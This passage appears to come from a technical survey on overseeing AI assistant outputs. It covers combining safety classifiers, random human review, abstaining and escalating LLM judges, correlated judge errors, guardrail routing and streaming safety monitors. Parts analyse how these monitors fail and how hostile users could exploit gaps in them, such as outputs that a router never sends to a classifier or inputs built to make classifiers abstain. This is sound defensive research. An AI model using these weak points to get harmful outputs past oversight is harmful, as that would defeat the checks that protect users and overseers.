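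The two results differ because Gangrade and colleagues compare the combiner with a fixed list of classifiers, which amounts to a fixed list of possible cutoffs. Once the wrong cutoffs are ruled out, no disagreement remains about where the cutoff is. Réveillard and colleagues instead allow the cutoff to be anywhere.

If the severities are instead drawn at random from a fixed distribution, few outputs fall into the gap once it is small. Réveillard and colleagues' most cautious algorithm requests a review only if an output's severity lies outside the ranges that reviewers have already confirmed for each label. With a million outputs, half of them harmful, it would need about 53 reviews on average and make no errors.

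The regret bound for this algorithm, however, grows as $(\log T)^d$, where *d* is the number of dimensions used to describe an output. For *T* = one million outputs, $(\log T)^d$ exceeds a million at *d* = 6. The numerical descriptions that language models produce usually have hundreds of dimensions.

### Random review

A company can also learn from random checks without abstaining more often. The combiner gives its verdict as usual, and a reviewer then checks each output with probability *q*. If the reviewer checks it, the combiner records each classifier's loss as $\ell/q$ instead of $\ell$. If not, it records zero and leaves the weights unchanged. The average recorded loss is

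$$q \times \frac{\ell}{q} + (1-q) \times 0 = \ell,$$

so the record is right on average, whatever the outputs are and whatever the combiner decided.

With *q* at 2%, each error that a reviewer finds counts as 50. If a classifier makes 1,000 errors in a million outputs, reviewers will find about 20 of them on average, which gives an estimate of 1,000. But the number found varies by chance, so the estimate will typically be off by about 220.

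This noise increases the regret. For Hedge with learning rate η, the usual proof limits the expected regret by (ln *N*)/η plus η/2 times the sum of the average squared losses. A recorded loss of $\ell/q$ has an average square of $\ell^2/q$, so the second term becomes 1/*q* times larger. With the best choice of η, the bound is

$$R_T \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,T\ln N}{q}}.$$

For 20 classifiers and a million outputs, the bound is 2,448 if reviewers check everything and about 17,300 if they check 2%. (The 2,448 is twice the earlier 1,224 because this proof is cruder.) Cutting the number of reviews by a factor of 50 therefore raises the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.

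Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, find the same factor in a related problem. Their system sends each prompt to one of several language models and can have the responses judged in only *m* of *T* rounds. This limit multiplies the regret bound by $\sqrt{T/m}$, and they prove that no algorithm can achieve a better dependence on *m*.

Their algorithm requests judgments at regular intervals, each time on the past prompt that would be most informative. If it always requested a judgment on the latest prompt instead, an adversary could send unrepresentative prompts at exactly those moments, and the regret could grow in proportion to *T*. Random review avoids this as long as nobody can predict which outputs the reviewers will check.

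A factor of 7 may sound acceptable, but rare harms make the cost much higher. Under full feedback, Hedge made fewer than five errors on average in a million outputs if one of 20 classifiers was perfect. With random review, the same proof with η = *q* gives an expected loss of at most

$$2L^* + \frac{2\ln N}{q},$$

where *L*\* is the total loss of the best classifier. Even if that classifier is perfect, the bound is 300 at *q* = 2%. If only 50 of the million outputs are harmful, the combiner could miss all of them without breaking the guarantee. On average, the reviewers would see just one.

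The company can improve on this by reviewing suspicious outputs more often. The method still works if *q* varies between outputs, as long as the combiner divides each loss by that output's *q*. Suppose a test flags 10,000 outputs as suspicious, including 40 of the 50 harmful ones. Reviewing all 10,000, and about 1% of the rest, takes the same 20,000 reviews and finds all 40. But *q* must never be zero, because if reviewers never check outputs that every classifier considers safe, the combiner can't learn about mistakes that all the classifiers share.

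### Two recent algorithms for partial feedback

In Dang and colleagues' work on experts whose availability varies, the system learns only whether its chosen action was correct. If it passes an output to the code classifier, it gets no feedback on whether the chemistry classifier would have been right. The inputs may be adversarial and the experts' reliability may drift, but the correct label must depend on the input in a fixed way, though that relationship may be random.

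The algorithm usually takes the action that its current scoring rule prefers. With a probability that falls over time, it instead picks at random among the possible labels and the available experts, and it corrects for this by inverse-probability weighting. Its regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, slower than $T$ but faster than the $\sqrt{T}$ of Hedge with random review, if a single linear scoring rule would be nearly ideal for every input.

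Dang and colleagues also prove a bound that grows as $\sqrt{T}$ if, for every input, one action has nearly all of the total score. This is of little use for oversight because the scores of the possible labels alone add up to 1, so the condition can hold only if one label is almost certain and every available expert is almost worthless.

Random actions are also riskier than random reviews, because a random review helps the combiner learn without changing what the company releases. On the schedule that Dang and colleagues analyse, the system would take about 15,000 random actions in a million rounds. With two labels and three available classifiers, about 3,000 of these would be "harmless" verdicts chosen without regard to the output.

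*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) deals with censored feedback from users. A language model answers a question if its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. Users give each answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The algorithm, ExAUL, chooses among 1,000 thresholds to try to keep the selective risk near a target.

ExAUL learns more from each response by using the order of the thresholds. If an answer with a confidence of 0.7 gets a thumbs-down, this counts against every threshold up to 0.7, since each would have let it through. If the model abstains, ExAUL learns only that all thresholds above the model's confidence would have abstained too. Without sharing feedback across thresholds in this way, the regret bound for 1,000 thresholds would be about 32 times larger. Lee and colleagues then convert the regret bound into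 a limit on how far the selective risk can exceed the target.

In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions with a 10% target, ExAUL reduced the selective risk of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 19% without abstention to about 11%. It did less well when most of the questions were hard. In mixed streams of 60,000 questions with the same target, the selective risk was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from the harder of two datasets and 13.8% when four fifths did. The 13.8% is above the target but within the theorem's bound, which for a stream of that length is about 15% even if the model answers every question.

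The selective risk also varied widely within those streams, from roughly 16–21% on the harder dataset to 5–7% on the easier one. A company that set one target for all its outputs could meet it overall but miss it badly in chemistry.

In these experiments, other language models gave the feedback instead of users. For the two question datasets, the model giving feedback agreed with human annotators on 92% of about 4,300 responses. Users may give much less reliable feedback on harmful responses, because someone who asked for a malicious script has no reason to give it a thumbs-down.

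### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A company with no correct labels can still observe how often its classifiers agree. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) uses this agreement to produce training data without hand labelling. People write many rough rules that each label some examples and abstain on the rest. The method estimates each rule's accuracy from the pattern of agreements, combines the rules' votes into a probable label for each example, and trains a model on those labels.

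A small case shows how this is possible. Suppose classifier *i* is right with probability $a_i$ when it answers, whether the output is harmful or harmless, and that the classifiers' errors are independent once the correct label is fixed. Two classifiers agree if both are right or both are wrong. The share of outputs on which they agree, minus the share on which they disagree, is then

$$(2a_i - 1)(2a_j - 1),$$

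counting only the outputs that both have scored.

Suppose the code and general classifiers agree on 74% of the outputs they share, the code and chemistry classifiers on 66%, and the general and chemistry classifiers on 62%. The differences between agreement and disagreement are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the code classifier,

$$2a - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8,$$

so its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for the general classifier and 70% for the chemistry classifier. It requires every pair to share some outputs, and it assumes that the classifiers are better than chance, since accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreements.

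The estimates can be badly wrong if the classifiers' errors aren't independent. Suppose all three classifiers are right 70% of the time, but the first two are copies of the same model. The copies agree with each other on every output, and each agrees with the third on 58% of them. The formula then estimates that both copies are 100% accurate and the third is 58% accurate. Ratner and colleagues let users declare that certain rules depend on each other, but a company would first have to know about the dependence.

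Rare harms cause a different failure. Three classifiers that call every output "harmless" always agree, so the method would rate them as perfect, although their recall is zero.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, works out what can be concluded with certainty from how often classifiers agree, without assuming they are independent. If two classifiers disagree on 150 of 1,000 outputs, at least one is wrong each time, so at least one of them made 75 or more errors. A company that required fewer than 75 errors from each would know that at least one had failed, but not which. If the two agree on every output, no number of errors can be ruled out, because both could be wrong every time.

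### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes a specialist can't give the correct answer but can reject a wrong one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgments.

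Each question has *K* possible answers, each in a different expert's field. The evaluator picks one expert per question at random and asks whether the correct answer is in that expert's field. A "yes" reveals the correct label, and a "no" rules out one option.

If the system's accuracy is *A*, it answers wrongly with probability 1 − *A*. Since the ruled-out option is a random one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, a wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(*K* − 1). The system therefore picks the ruled-out option with probability (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1). If *v* is the observed share of questions on which it avoids that option, the estimate of its accuracy is

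$$\hat A = (K-1)\,v - (K-2).$$

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

A label that rules out one option provides less information than a label that names the right one. With *K* options and an accuracy of *A*, the evaluator therefore needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many labels for equal precision. This is about 4 times as many with four options and an accuracy of 70%, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

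On the medical exam questions of MedQA, 300 labels that only ruled out an option gave an accuracy estimate of 92.7%, the same as the full answer key. The method did worse when the task was to assign Japanese financial reports to 16 industries. Yin and colleagues estimated an accuracy of 19% from ordinary labels and 11% from labels that only ruled out an industry. The second estimate had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, even though it used 15 times as many labels. Combining the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gave 18% and a slightly smaller standard deviation than ordinary labels alone.

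Yin and colleagues generated the rejections in these tests from answer keys, not from actual specialists, so none of the rejections was mistaken. Real experts make mistakes, and the formula multiplies any resulting error in *v* by *K* − 1. With 16 options, an error of one percentage point becomes 15 percentage points.

A rejection is also more informative than an abstention. In this setting, an expert who says "not my field" asserts that the correct answer is outside that field. The chemistry classifier may return no score because it lacks competence or because it lacks confidence. The company could use Yin and colleagues' estimator only if its classifiers reported these two cases differently.

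### Why calibration can't replace labels

Calibrating each classifier on its own isn't enough to let a company avoid learning how to combine them. When a calibrated classifier gives outputs a 0.8 probability of being harmful, 80% of them are. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study fixed rules that turn several calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no verdict. They prove that any such rule that is never less accurate than the worst classifier must always follow the same classifier, except when another one gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

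Ten outputs are enough to show the problem:

| Number of outputs | Classifier A | Classifier B | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | harmless |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | harmless |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | all harmful |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 harmful, 2 harmless |

Both classifiers are calibrated. Each gives five of the ten outputs a 0.8 probability of being harmful, and four of those five are harmful. Each gives the other five a probability of 0.4, and two of those are harmful. With a cutoff of 0.5, each classifier is right on seven outputs. They disagree on two outputs, both harmless. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.6 for each of these two, so the combiner wrongly flags both and is right on only six of the ten. Following the more confident classifier does no better.

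The rule fails because calibration describes each classifier separately, so it doesn't indicate which one is right when they disagree. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around the theorem. The classifiers can make their predictions independently, which is close to what data programming assumes, or the combiner can learn from outcomes how the classifiers behave together.

Feedback on outcomes therefore removes one of the theorem's conditions, that the company must fix its rule without knowing this joint behaviour. In the example, the company could add a sleeping expert that is awake only when A and B disagree and always answers "harmless". With enough labels, the combiner would learn to follow this expert, raising the score from seven to eight. But those labels must come from outputs on which A and B disagree, and under censored feedback, a combiner that abstained on all of those outputs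 would never receive any.

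## How well does abstaining and escalating work with current AI judges?

The learning methods described so far need new labels for as long as the combiner runs. A company can instead gather labels before deployment and use them to decide how confident a judge must be before its verdict counts. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) develops this method for language models that read two answers and pick the one people would prefer. These judges compare quality and don't look for harm, but the method can be used for any verdict people can check.

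### Setting the thresholds

A case passes through a series of judges, from the cheapest to the strongest:

1. The cheapest judge gives a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. If the confidence reaches that judge's threshold, the verdict stands.
3. If it doesn't, the judge abstains and the case goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold.
4. If the last judge abstains too, the case gets no verdict.

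A language model's own probability for its verdict is a poor measure of confidence. On the AlpacaEval dataset, GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities differed from its rate of agreement with people by 0.217 on average, mostly because it was overconfident. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the judge several times, each time with a few examples of one annotator's choices, and average the resulting probabilities. If these "simulated annotators" disagree, the confidence is low. This method cut the average gap to 0.095. Imitating real people seems to explain only a small part of the improvement, since examples with randomly assigned choices cut the gap to 0.113.

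To set a threshold, the company needs examples that people have already judged. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagrees with the people on the examples that reach the threshold, and uses that count to calculate the highest plausible true disagreement rate. It uses the last threshold before this upper limit exceeds the target rate α.

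Suppose the company wants at most 10% disagreement and accepts a 10% risk of setting the threshold too low, and that at some step 200 examples reach the threshold. If the true disagreement rate were 10%, the chance of seeing 14 or fewer disagreements would be 9%, and the chance of seeing 15 or fewer would be 14%. The threshold therefore passes only with 14 or fewer disagreements, an observed rate of at most 7%. With 21 examples, it couldn't pass even if the judge agreed with people every time. A target of 0.1% would require about 2,300 examples with no disagreements.

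In a series of judges, the company sets each later threshold using only the examples on which all the earlier judges abstained. It also divides the accepted risk among the judges. With three judges, each gets a third of the 10%, which lowers the limit in the example from 14 disagreements to 12.

The resulting guarantee has two layers. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled examples, the thresholds satisfy

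$$P(\text{verdict agrees with people} \mid \text{some judge accepts the case}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

for new cases from the same distribution as the examples. Here δ is the accepted risk, and "people" means the majority of annotators where a case has several.

Jung and colleagues tested abstaining and escalating on 1,000 random splits of the data, with 500 labelled examples and δ = 10%. The judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. On chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement, the system met the target in 91.0% of the splits and gave a verdict on 63.2% of cases. GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of those verdicts. When GPT-4 judged every case, it agreed with people about 78% of the time and never met the target. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its confidence was above 85% met the target in 0.1% of the splits.

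The system left about 36.8% of the conversations without a verdict. At that rate, a company with a million outputs a day would need people to review about 368,000 of them. People also found these cases harder. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on the cases where the judges abstained, compared with 90.2% on the rest.

Using several simulated annotators is also expensive. Compared with asking GPT-4 once about every case, the system cost 2.85 times as much with five annotators and 0.66 times as much with one. Coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9% when it used one instead of five.

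### How this differs from a regret bound

A regret bound limits how much worse the combiner does than a benchmark, while *Trust or Escalate* limits the disagreement rate itself. If every classifier is wrong on 30% of outputs, a combiner with zero regret can also be wrong on 30%. A company that calibrated the same classifiers to a 10% target could accept few cases, if any.

The calibrated system depends on future outputs resembling the labelled examples. Suppose 20% of accepted outputs are scripts and the rest are letters, and the judge disagrees with people on 20% of the scripts and 5% of the letters. The overall disagreement rate is 8%, which is within the target. If users start asking for more code and scripts rise to 60% of accepted outputs, the rate becomes 14%, even though the judge hasn't changed. The company gets no warning because it stopped collecting labels after setting the threshold.

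A sleeping-experts combiner would keep learning after such a change, and its bound would still hold. But it needs labels throughout, and the bound only guarantees that it does nearly as well as the best classifier or mixture, which might also be wrong on 14% of the new outputs. SafePredict and ExAUL fall between these approaches, since they limit the error rate on answered cases but need continuing feedback.

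A company could calibrate its thresholds and also review a random sample of accepted outputs. In the example, a review of 1,000 accepted outputs after the change would find about 140 disagreements, compared with at most about 100 expected if the system were within its target. The company would then know it had to collect new examples and recalibrate.

Jung and colleagues did test one change in the data, taking the labelled examples from conversations with some chatbots and testing the judges on conversations with others. The system still met the 85% target in 91.0% of the splits, though coverage fell to 55.4%. This is encouraging for a company that replaces its assistant with a new model, but it provides little evidence about users who choose their inputs to cause errors.

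As with SafePredict, meeting the target means little when harms are rare, because a judge that always confidently answers "harmless" would meet it.

### When confidence is a poor guide

Abstaining and escalating works best if the judge's agreement with people rises steadily with its confidence. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement doesn't always rise this way, even with simulated annotators and GPT-4 as the judge.

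Jin and colleagues' remedy is to train a small neural network to estimate confidence from the judge's probabilities under many different sets of example choices. The network trains on pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't, and incurs a loss unless it gives the first a higher confidence by some margin γ. They prove that the share of pairs it misorders on new data is at most its training loss plus a term that shrinks as γ grows. But a larger γ also makes the training loss harder to reduce, so the training procedure adjusts γ as it goes.

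Jin and colleagues report that this approach met the target agreement more often across several datasets and judges. Its drawback is that the judge must run once for every set of examples, which means 155 runs per case with five annotators and five examples each. They also warn that a single confidence estimator may not transfer reliably between tasks, which matters for a company that handles code, chemistry and letters.

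A judge's confidence is a worse guide to its agreement with people when it has to choose among many answers, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*. A judge that divides its probability among 20 candidates gives even the best one a small share, which makes its confidence less informative. Li and colleagues compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the stricter one had lower agreement with people. This share is 0 if agreement always rises with the threshold and about 0.5 if the two are unrelated. For Llama-3-8B on chatbot conversations, it rose from 0.24 with 5 candidates to 0.46 with 20. For GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, it rose from 0.12 to 0.33.

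Their method therefore splits the decision into two steps, and first shortlists the judge's top *k* candidates. To choose *k*, the company checks where the judge ranked people's favourite in each labelled example. With 999 examples and a 10% allowance for misses, *k* is the 900th-smallest of these ranks. If the favourite was among the top three in 900 of the examples, a shortlist of three is enough.

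The judge then picks one candidate from the shortlist, and the pick stands only if it leads the runner-up by a large enough margin. The company sets this margin using labelled examples, as in *Trust or Escalate*. Li and colleagues report the share of wrongly ordered thresholds for four datasets and three judges. With 20 candidates, it was at most 0.08 in either stage. They also report that the two-stage method had higher coverage than the one-stage method and met the target more often.

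If the shortlist misses people's favourite at most 10% of the time and the final pick is wrong at most 5% of the time when the favourite is there, the combined guarantee is 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% agreement. This also assumes that the shortlist is at least as reliable on the accepted cases as on all cases. If the judge were most confident when the favourite was missing, the guarantee would fail. Li and colleagues support the assumption with data but can't prove it.

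The original guarantee seems to hold even with a bad ordering, provided that the company stops at the first threshold that fails, although both papers describe this guarantee as also dependent on a good ordering. The company can choose a threshold whose true disagreement rate is above the target only if the highest such threshold passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. However, a bad ordering does make the company stop early, so the judge accepts few cases.

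### Judges that make the same mistakes

Escalating to a stronger model depends on that model being right where the first one isn't. Panels of models depend on a similar assumption. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct.

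Kohli measured how strongly the errors of each pair of judges were correlated. If the average correlation is φ, then *k* judges provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent ones. The average was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best single judge on 71.8%. Nine judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when they had access to the correct labels.

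All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 29 of them. Neu and Zhivotovskiy's combiner abstains only when classifiers disagree, so it would have given a wrong verdict on all 29. The test overrepresents ambiguous items, where the "correct" label may be the choice of only a narrow majority. But by Kohli's more detailed estimate, ambiguity explained only 13% to 34% of the gap, depending on the dataset.

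In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the cases that a cascade would never escalate. They studied Jev, a cheap classifier that returns probabilities and no text, and three language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All four judged essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria.

Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded ratings. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. About 50% would have done so if the errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's wrong answer 94.8% of the time. The three original models also repeated 86.5% of the confident errors made by a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, compared with an expected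 48%.

The sample is small, and some of these "errors" are debatable. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on datasets with several raters per item, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. But the pattern also appears across all of Jev's errors. The language models repeated them 19 to 34 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent of Jev's on six of the seven datasets, and about 9 points more often on the seventh.

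A cascade can be more accurate than its stronger judge only if the first judge keeps and gets right some cases that the stronger judge would get wrong. With Jev as the first judge, the best cascade had at most 14 such cases on each graded dataset. Even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to choose the threshold, no cascade from Jev to one of the three models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. But on seven of nine datasets, a Jev-first cascade matched the best language model for less than half the cost.

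Escalation from one model to another is therefore mainly a way to cut costs. It adds little protection against confident errors, because the first judge never escalates them. Having a second model check every confident verdict wouldn't help much either, since only 10 of the 252 verdicts in the sample differed from Jev's answer. The company needs a check that makes different mistakes from the models, such as a human reviewer or, for code, a program that runs the script.

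As long as the human labels are sound, shared errors don't break the guarantee of *Trust or Escalate*, because the company sets every threshold against those labels. If GPT-4 makes the same mistakes as Mistral on the escalated examples, those mistakes count as disagreements with the labels, and GPT-4's threshold rises. The system then abstains more often, so correlated judges lower the coverage of a calibrated cascade.

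### Specialised safety classifiers

The judges in these two studies were mostly generalists that all attempted the same task. Specialists may complement each other better. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) uses a small labelled sample to sort candidate judges by what they add to the judges already in use. The system drops "copies", which add nothing, always calls "complements", which help on all kinds of cases, and calls "specialists" only on the kinds of cases where they helped.

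On JailbreakBench, a safety dataset, this approach was right on 85.3% of cases with an average of 2.3 calls per case. Calling all seven judges gave 84.1%, and the best single judge gave 83.5%. A cascade that called further judges only when the first was unsure averaged only 1.4 calls, but its average squared error was 0.121, compared with 0.109 for this approach. A model trained to combine all seven judges had a slightly lower error, 0.107. Zhu and colleagues used another safety classifier's output to decide when to call a specialist, so a company that doesn't already run such a classifier would also have to pay for one. On a large set of ordinary chatbot comparisons, no second judge was worth calling under this method.

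*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to guardrails. Its system, RouteGuard, has five small classifiers, for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. A separate router model reads each conversation and selects which of the five to run on it. RouteGuard then reports every violation that any selected classifier finds.

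Specialist classifiers helped most in fields with unusual rules. On agent safety, the specialist had an F1 score of 94.4, compared with 80.6 for a general classifier of the same size. On non-violent misconduct, the general classifier was slightly better, at 82.6 against 81.5. On data similar to the training data, the full RouteGuard system matched the best single model at telling safe from unsafe conversations, with 89.2% accuracy. On two datasets left out of training, RouteGuard reached 87.1%, against 84.8% for the best of four single models, and was clearly better at naming the type of violation.

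RouteGuard handles abstention in a risky way, however. If the router classifies a conversation as benign, it calls no classifier and the system outputs "safe". A malicious script that the router misses therefore gets the same verdict as a script that the cybersecurity classifier has checked and cleared. The specialists don't abstain either, since each returns "none" both for a harmless output in its own field and for any output outside it. The company could distinguish these cases by recording which classifiers the router called, and by sending a reviewer some of the conversations that reached none of them.

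### A limit on false alarms

A company may also want to stop a harmful output while the assistant is still writing it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, ICML workshop, 2026) studies a monitor that receives a new safety score after each step or word. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. The alarm can stop the output or escalate it to a stronger model or a person.

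The company sets the threshold on labelled examples to limit false alarms. For example, it might have 199 safe conversations and tolerate false alarms on 5% of safe outputs. It then picks the highest threshold for which the number of false alarms plus one, divided by 200, is at most 0.05, so it allows up to nine false alarms. The false-alarm rate on similar data is then at most 5% on average over possible sets of examples. A stricter version, similar to *Trust or Escalate*, keeps the rate below 5% with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a version that limits missed detections instead.

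This simple monitor kept false alarms within the limit on all the datasets, and it usually raised its alarms earlier than a more complex statistical test. The share of harmful outputs it caught depended on the classifier it used. It caught nearly all of them with a classifier trained to spot harm word by word, but fewer than 80% at every setting with Llama Guard on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. In a test on mathematical errors, a dedicated scoring model caught over 90% when the company tolerated 30% false alarms. The language model's own word probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to use, caught about half.

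A limit on the false alarm rate also allows a large number of false alarms when harm is rare. With a 5% limit, a stream of a million outputs, 50 of them harmful, could produce about 50,000 false alarms, or 1,000 for each harmful output.

Schirmer and colleagues suggest combining several safety scores as a next step. Sleeping-experts methods address this problem, but the systems above use other approaches. *Trust or Escalate* consults its judges in a fixed order, Zhu and colleagues learn from a labelled sample what each pattern of verdicts implies, and RouteGuard reports whatever any chosen classifier flags. None of these papers describes a deployed oversight system that uses sleeping-experts weights, so they provide no evidence of how the method would perform in practice.

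## Can someone gain by sending inputs that make the classifiers abstain?

In the cases so far, the classifiers abstained because an output was unfamiliar or ambiguous. A hostile user can also send requests to try to produce outputs on which they abstain. Whether that user gains anything depends mostly on what the company does with an output that has no verdict. The main theory assumes the easiest case, in which abstaining on a hostile input carries no penalty.

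### Free abstention on inserted inputs

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, introduced the model. Ordinary inputs arrive at random from one fixed distribution, and an adversary inserts as many others as it likes. An input here is whatever the combiner has to judge, which in oversight is an output of the assistant. Each round has three steps:

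1. The adversary either inserts an input of its choice or lets chance supply an ordinary one.
2. The combiner sees the input, but not where it came from, and answers "harmful", answers "harmless" or abstains.
3. The correct label arrives.

The combiner's error is the number of wrong answers on all inputs plus the number of abstentions on ordinary inputs. Abstaining on an input that the adversary inserted doesn't add to the error. The adversary can't falsify labels, because a single rule from a known family gives the correct label of every input.

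The family of classifiers could be the severity cutoffs that Réveillard and colleagues studied. An adversary could keep targeting severities between those of the worst output known to be harmless and the mildest one known to be harmful. A combiner that abstains in this range never errs.

It also rarely abstains on ordinary outputs. Among the first *n* of them, only the two closest to the cutoff, one on each side, would have fallen in the gap if they had arrived last. Since ordinary outputs arrive in random order, the *n*th falls in the gap with probability at most 2/*n*. Over a million rounds, this adds up to at most about 28 needless abstentions. The adversary's inputs can only narrow the gap. In Réveillard and colleagues' setting, the same adversary does damage because every review is penalized.

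### The weighted shattering potential

For richer families, the bounds depend on the VC dimension *d*, the size of the largest set of inputs that the family "shatters", meaning that it can label the set in every possible way. Cutoffs have dimension 1 because a cutoff can label any one output harmful or harmless, but no cutoff labels the milder of two outputs harmful and the more severe one harmless. Rules that compare a weighted sum of nine features with a cutoff have dimension 10.

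Goel and colleagues gave an algorithm for a combiner that has access to the distribution of ordinary inputs. The algorithm makes at most *d*² ln *T* mistakes and 6*d* needless abstentions over *T* rounds, or about 1,400 mistakes and 60 needless abstentions when *d* = 10 and *T* is a million. They conjectured that *d* could replace *d*² in the limit on mistakes, and Blanchard and colleagues proved it.

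Blanchard and colleagues' proof uses one number to measure how much remains undecided. Let *V* be the set of rules that the combiner hasn't yet ruled out, and let $\rho_k(V)$ be the probability that *V* shatters *k* fresh ordinary inputs. The weighted shattering potential is

$$\Theta_\beta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k(V),$$

where the company chooses β. For each new input, the combiner calculates what the potential would become if the input were harmful and what it would become if it were harmless. If both values exceed three quarters of the current potential, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer with the higher value. After a mistake, it removes the rules that gave the wrong label.

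For cutoffs, the potential is 1 + β*g*, where *g* is the share of ordinary outputs that fall in the gap. Suppose β is 1,000 and *g* is 10%. The potential is then 101. A new output falls in the gap, with 1% of ordinary outputs between it and the lower end and 9% between it and the upper end. If it is harmful, the gap shrinks to the lower 1% and the potential to 11, and if it is harmless, the gap shrinks to 9% and the potential to 91. The combiner answers "harmless", and if that is wrong, the mistake removes nine tenths of the gap. The combiner abstains only when fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary outputs fall in the gap, so an output that lands there is suspicious.

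The limit on mistakes holds because each mistake cuts the potential by at least a quarter. The potential starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$ and never falls below 1, since the true rule always stays in *V*.

When the combiner abstains, the two possible potentials add up to more than 1.5 times the current one. Their sum can exceed the current potential only because of sets of inputs that *V* would still shatter with the new input added. For an ordinary input, this excess averages at most 1/β of the current potential, so it exceeds one half of that potential with probability at most 2/β. Together these arguments give

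$$\text{mistakes} \le \frac{d \ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{needless abstentions}] \le \frac{2T}{\beta}.$$

For *d* = 10 and a million rounds, the limits are:

| β | Mistakes | Needless abstentions, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 480 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 48 | 667,000 |

The limits hold even if the adversary inserts half of the inputs and reacts to everything the combiner does. The combiner needs a label only after a mistake, so it can also work under censored feedback. But if 50 of the million outputs are harmful, a limit of 240 mistakes doesn't guarantee that the combiner catches any of them. To bring the limit below 50, the company would have to risk abstaining on about two thirds of its ordinary traffic.

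Knowing the distribution is also a strong assumption. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, note that Goel and colleagues' algorithm uses exact probabilities, and that estimating them in the obvious way would take a number of samples that grows as *T* to a power proportional to *d*. Even if that power were only *d*, the example would need 10⁶⁰ samples. Blanchard and colleagues also note that computing their potential typically takes time exponential in *d*.

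### When the company doesn't know its ordinary traffic

A company could try to learn the distribution from its records, but those records also contain the adversary's inputs. Edelman and Goel prove that not knowing the distribution unavoidably weakens the achievable guarantee, even at dimension 1.

The construction splits a million rounds into about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. The inputs in each block come from a group of about 1,000 possible inputs, exactly one of which is harmful. One block, chosen at random, contains the ordinary inputs, and the adversary inserts the inputs in all the other blocks. The combiner has no information that distinguishes the ordinary block from the others.

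If the combiner abstains, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it did so needlessly, and answering "harmless" before the harmful input has appeared carries about the same chance of a mistake. Either choice therefore adds about a thousandth of an error per round on average, and in roughly 37% of blocks the harmful input never appears, so the expected total grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. A combiner that knew the distribution would recognise the ordinary block and abstain on the rest without penalty.

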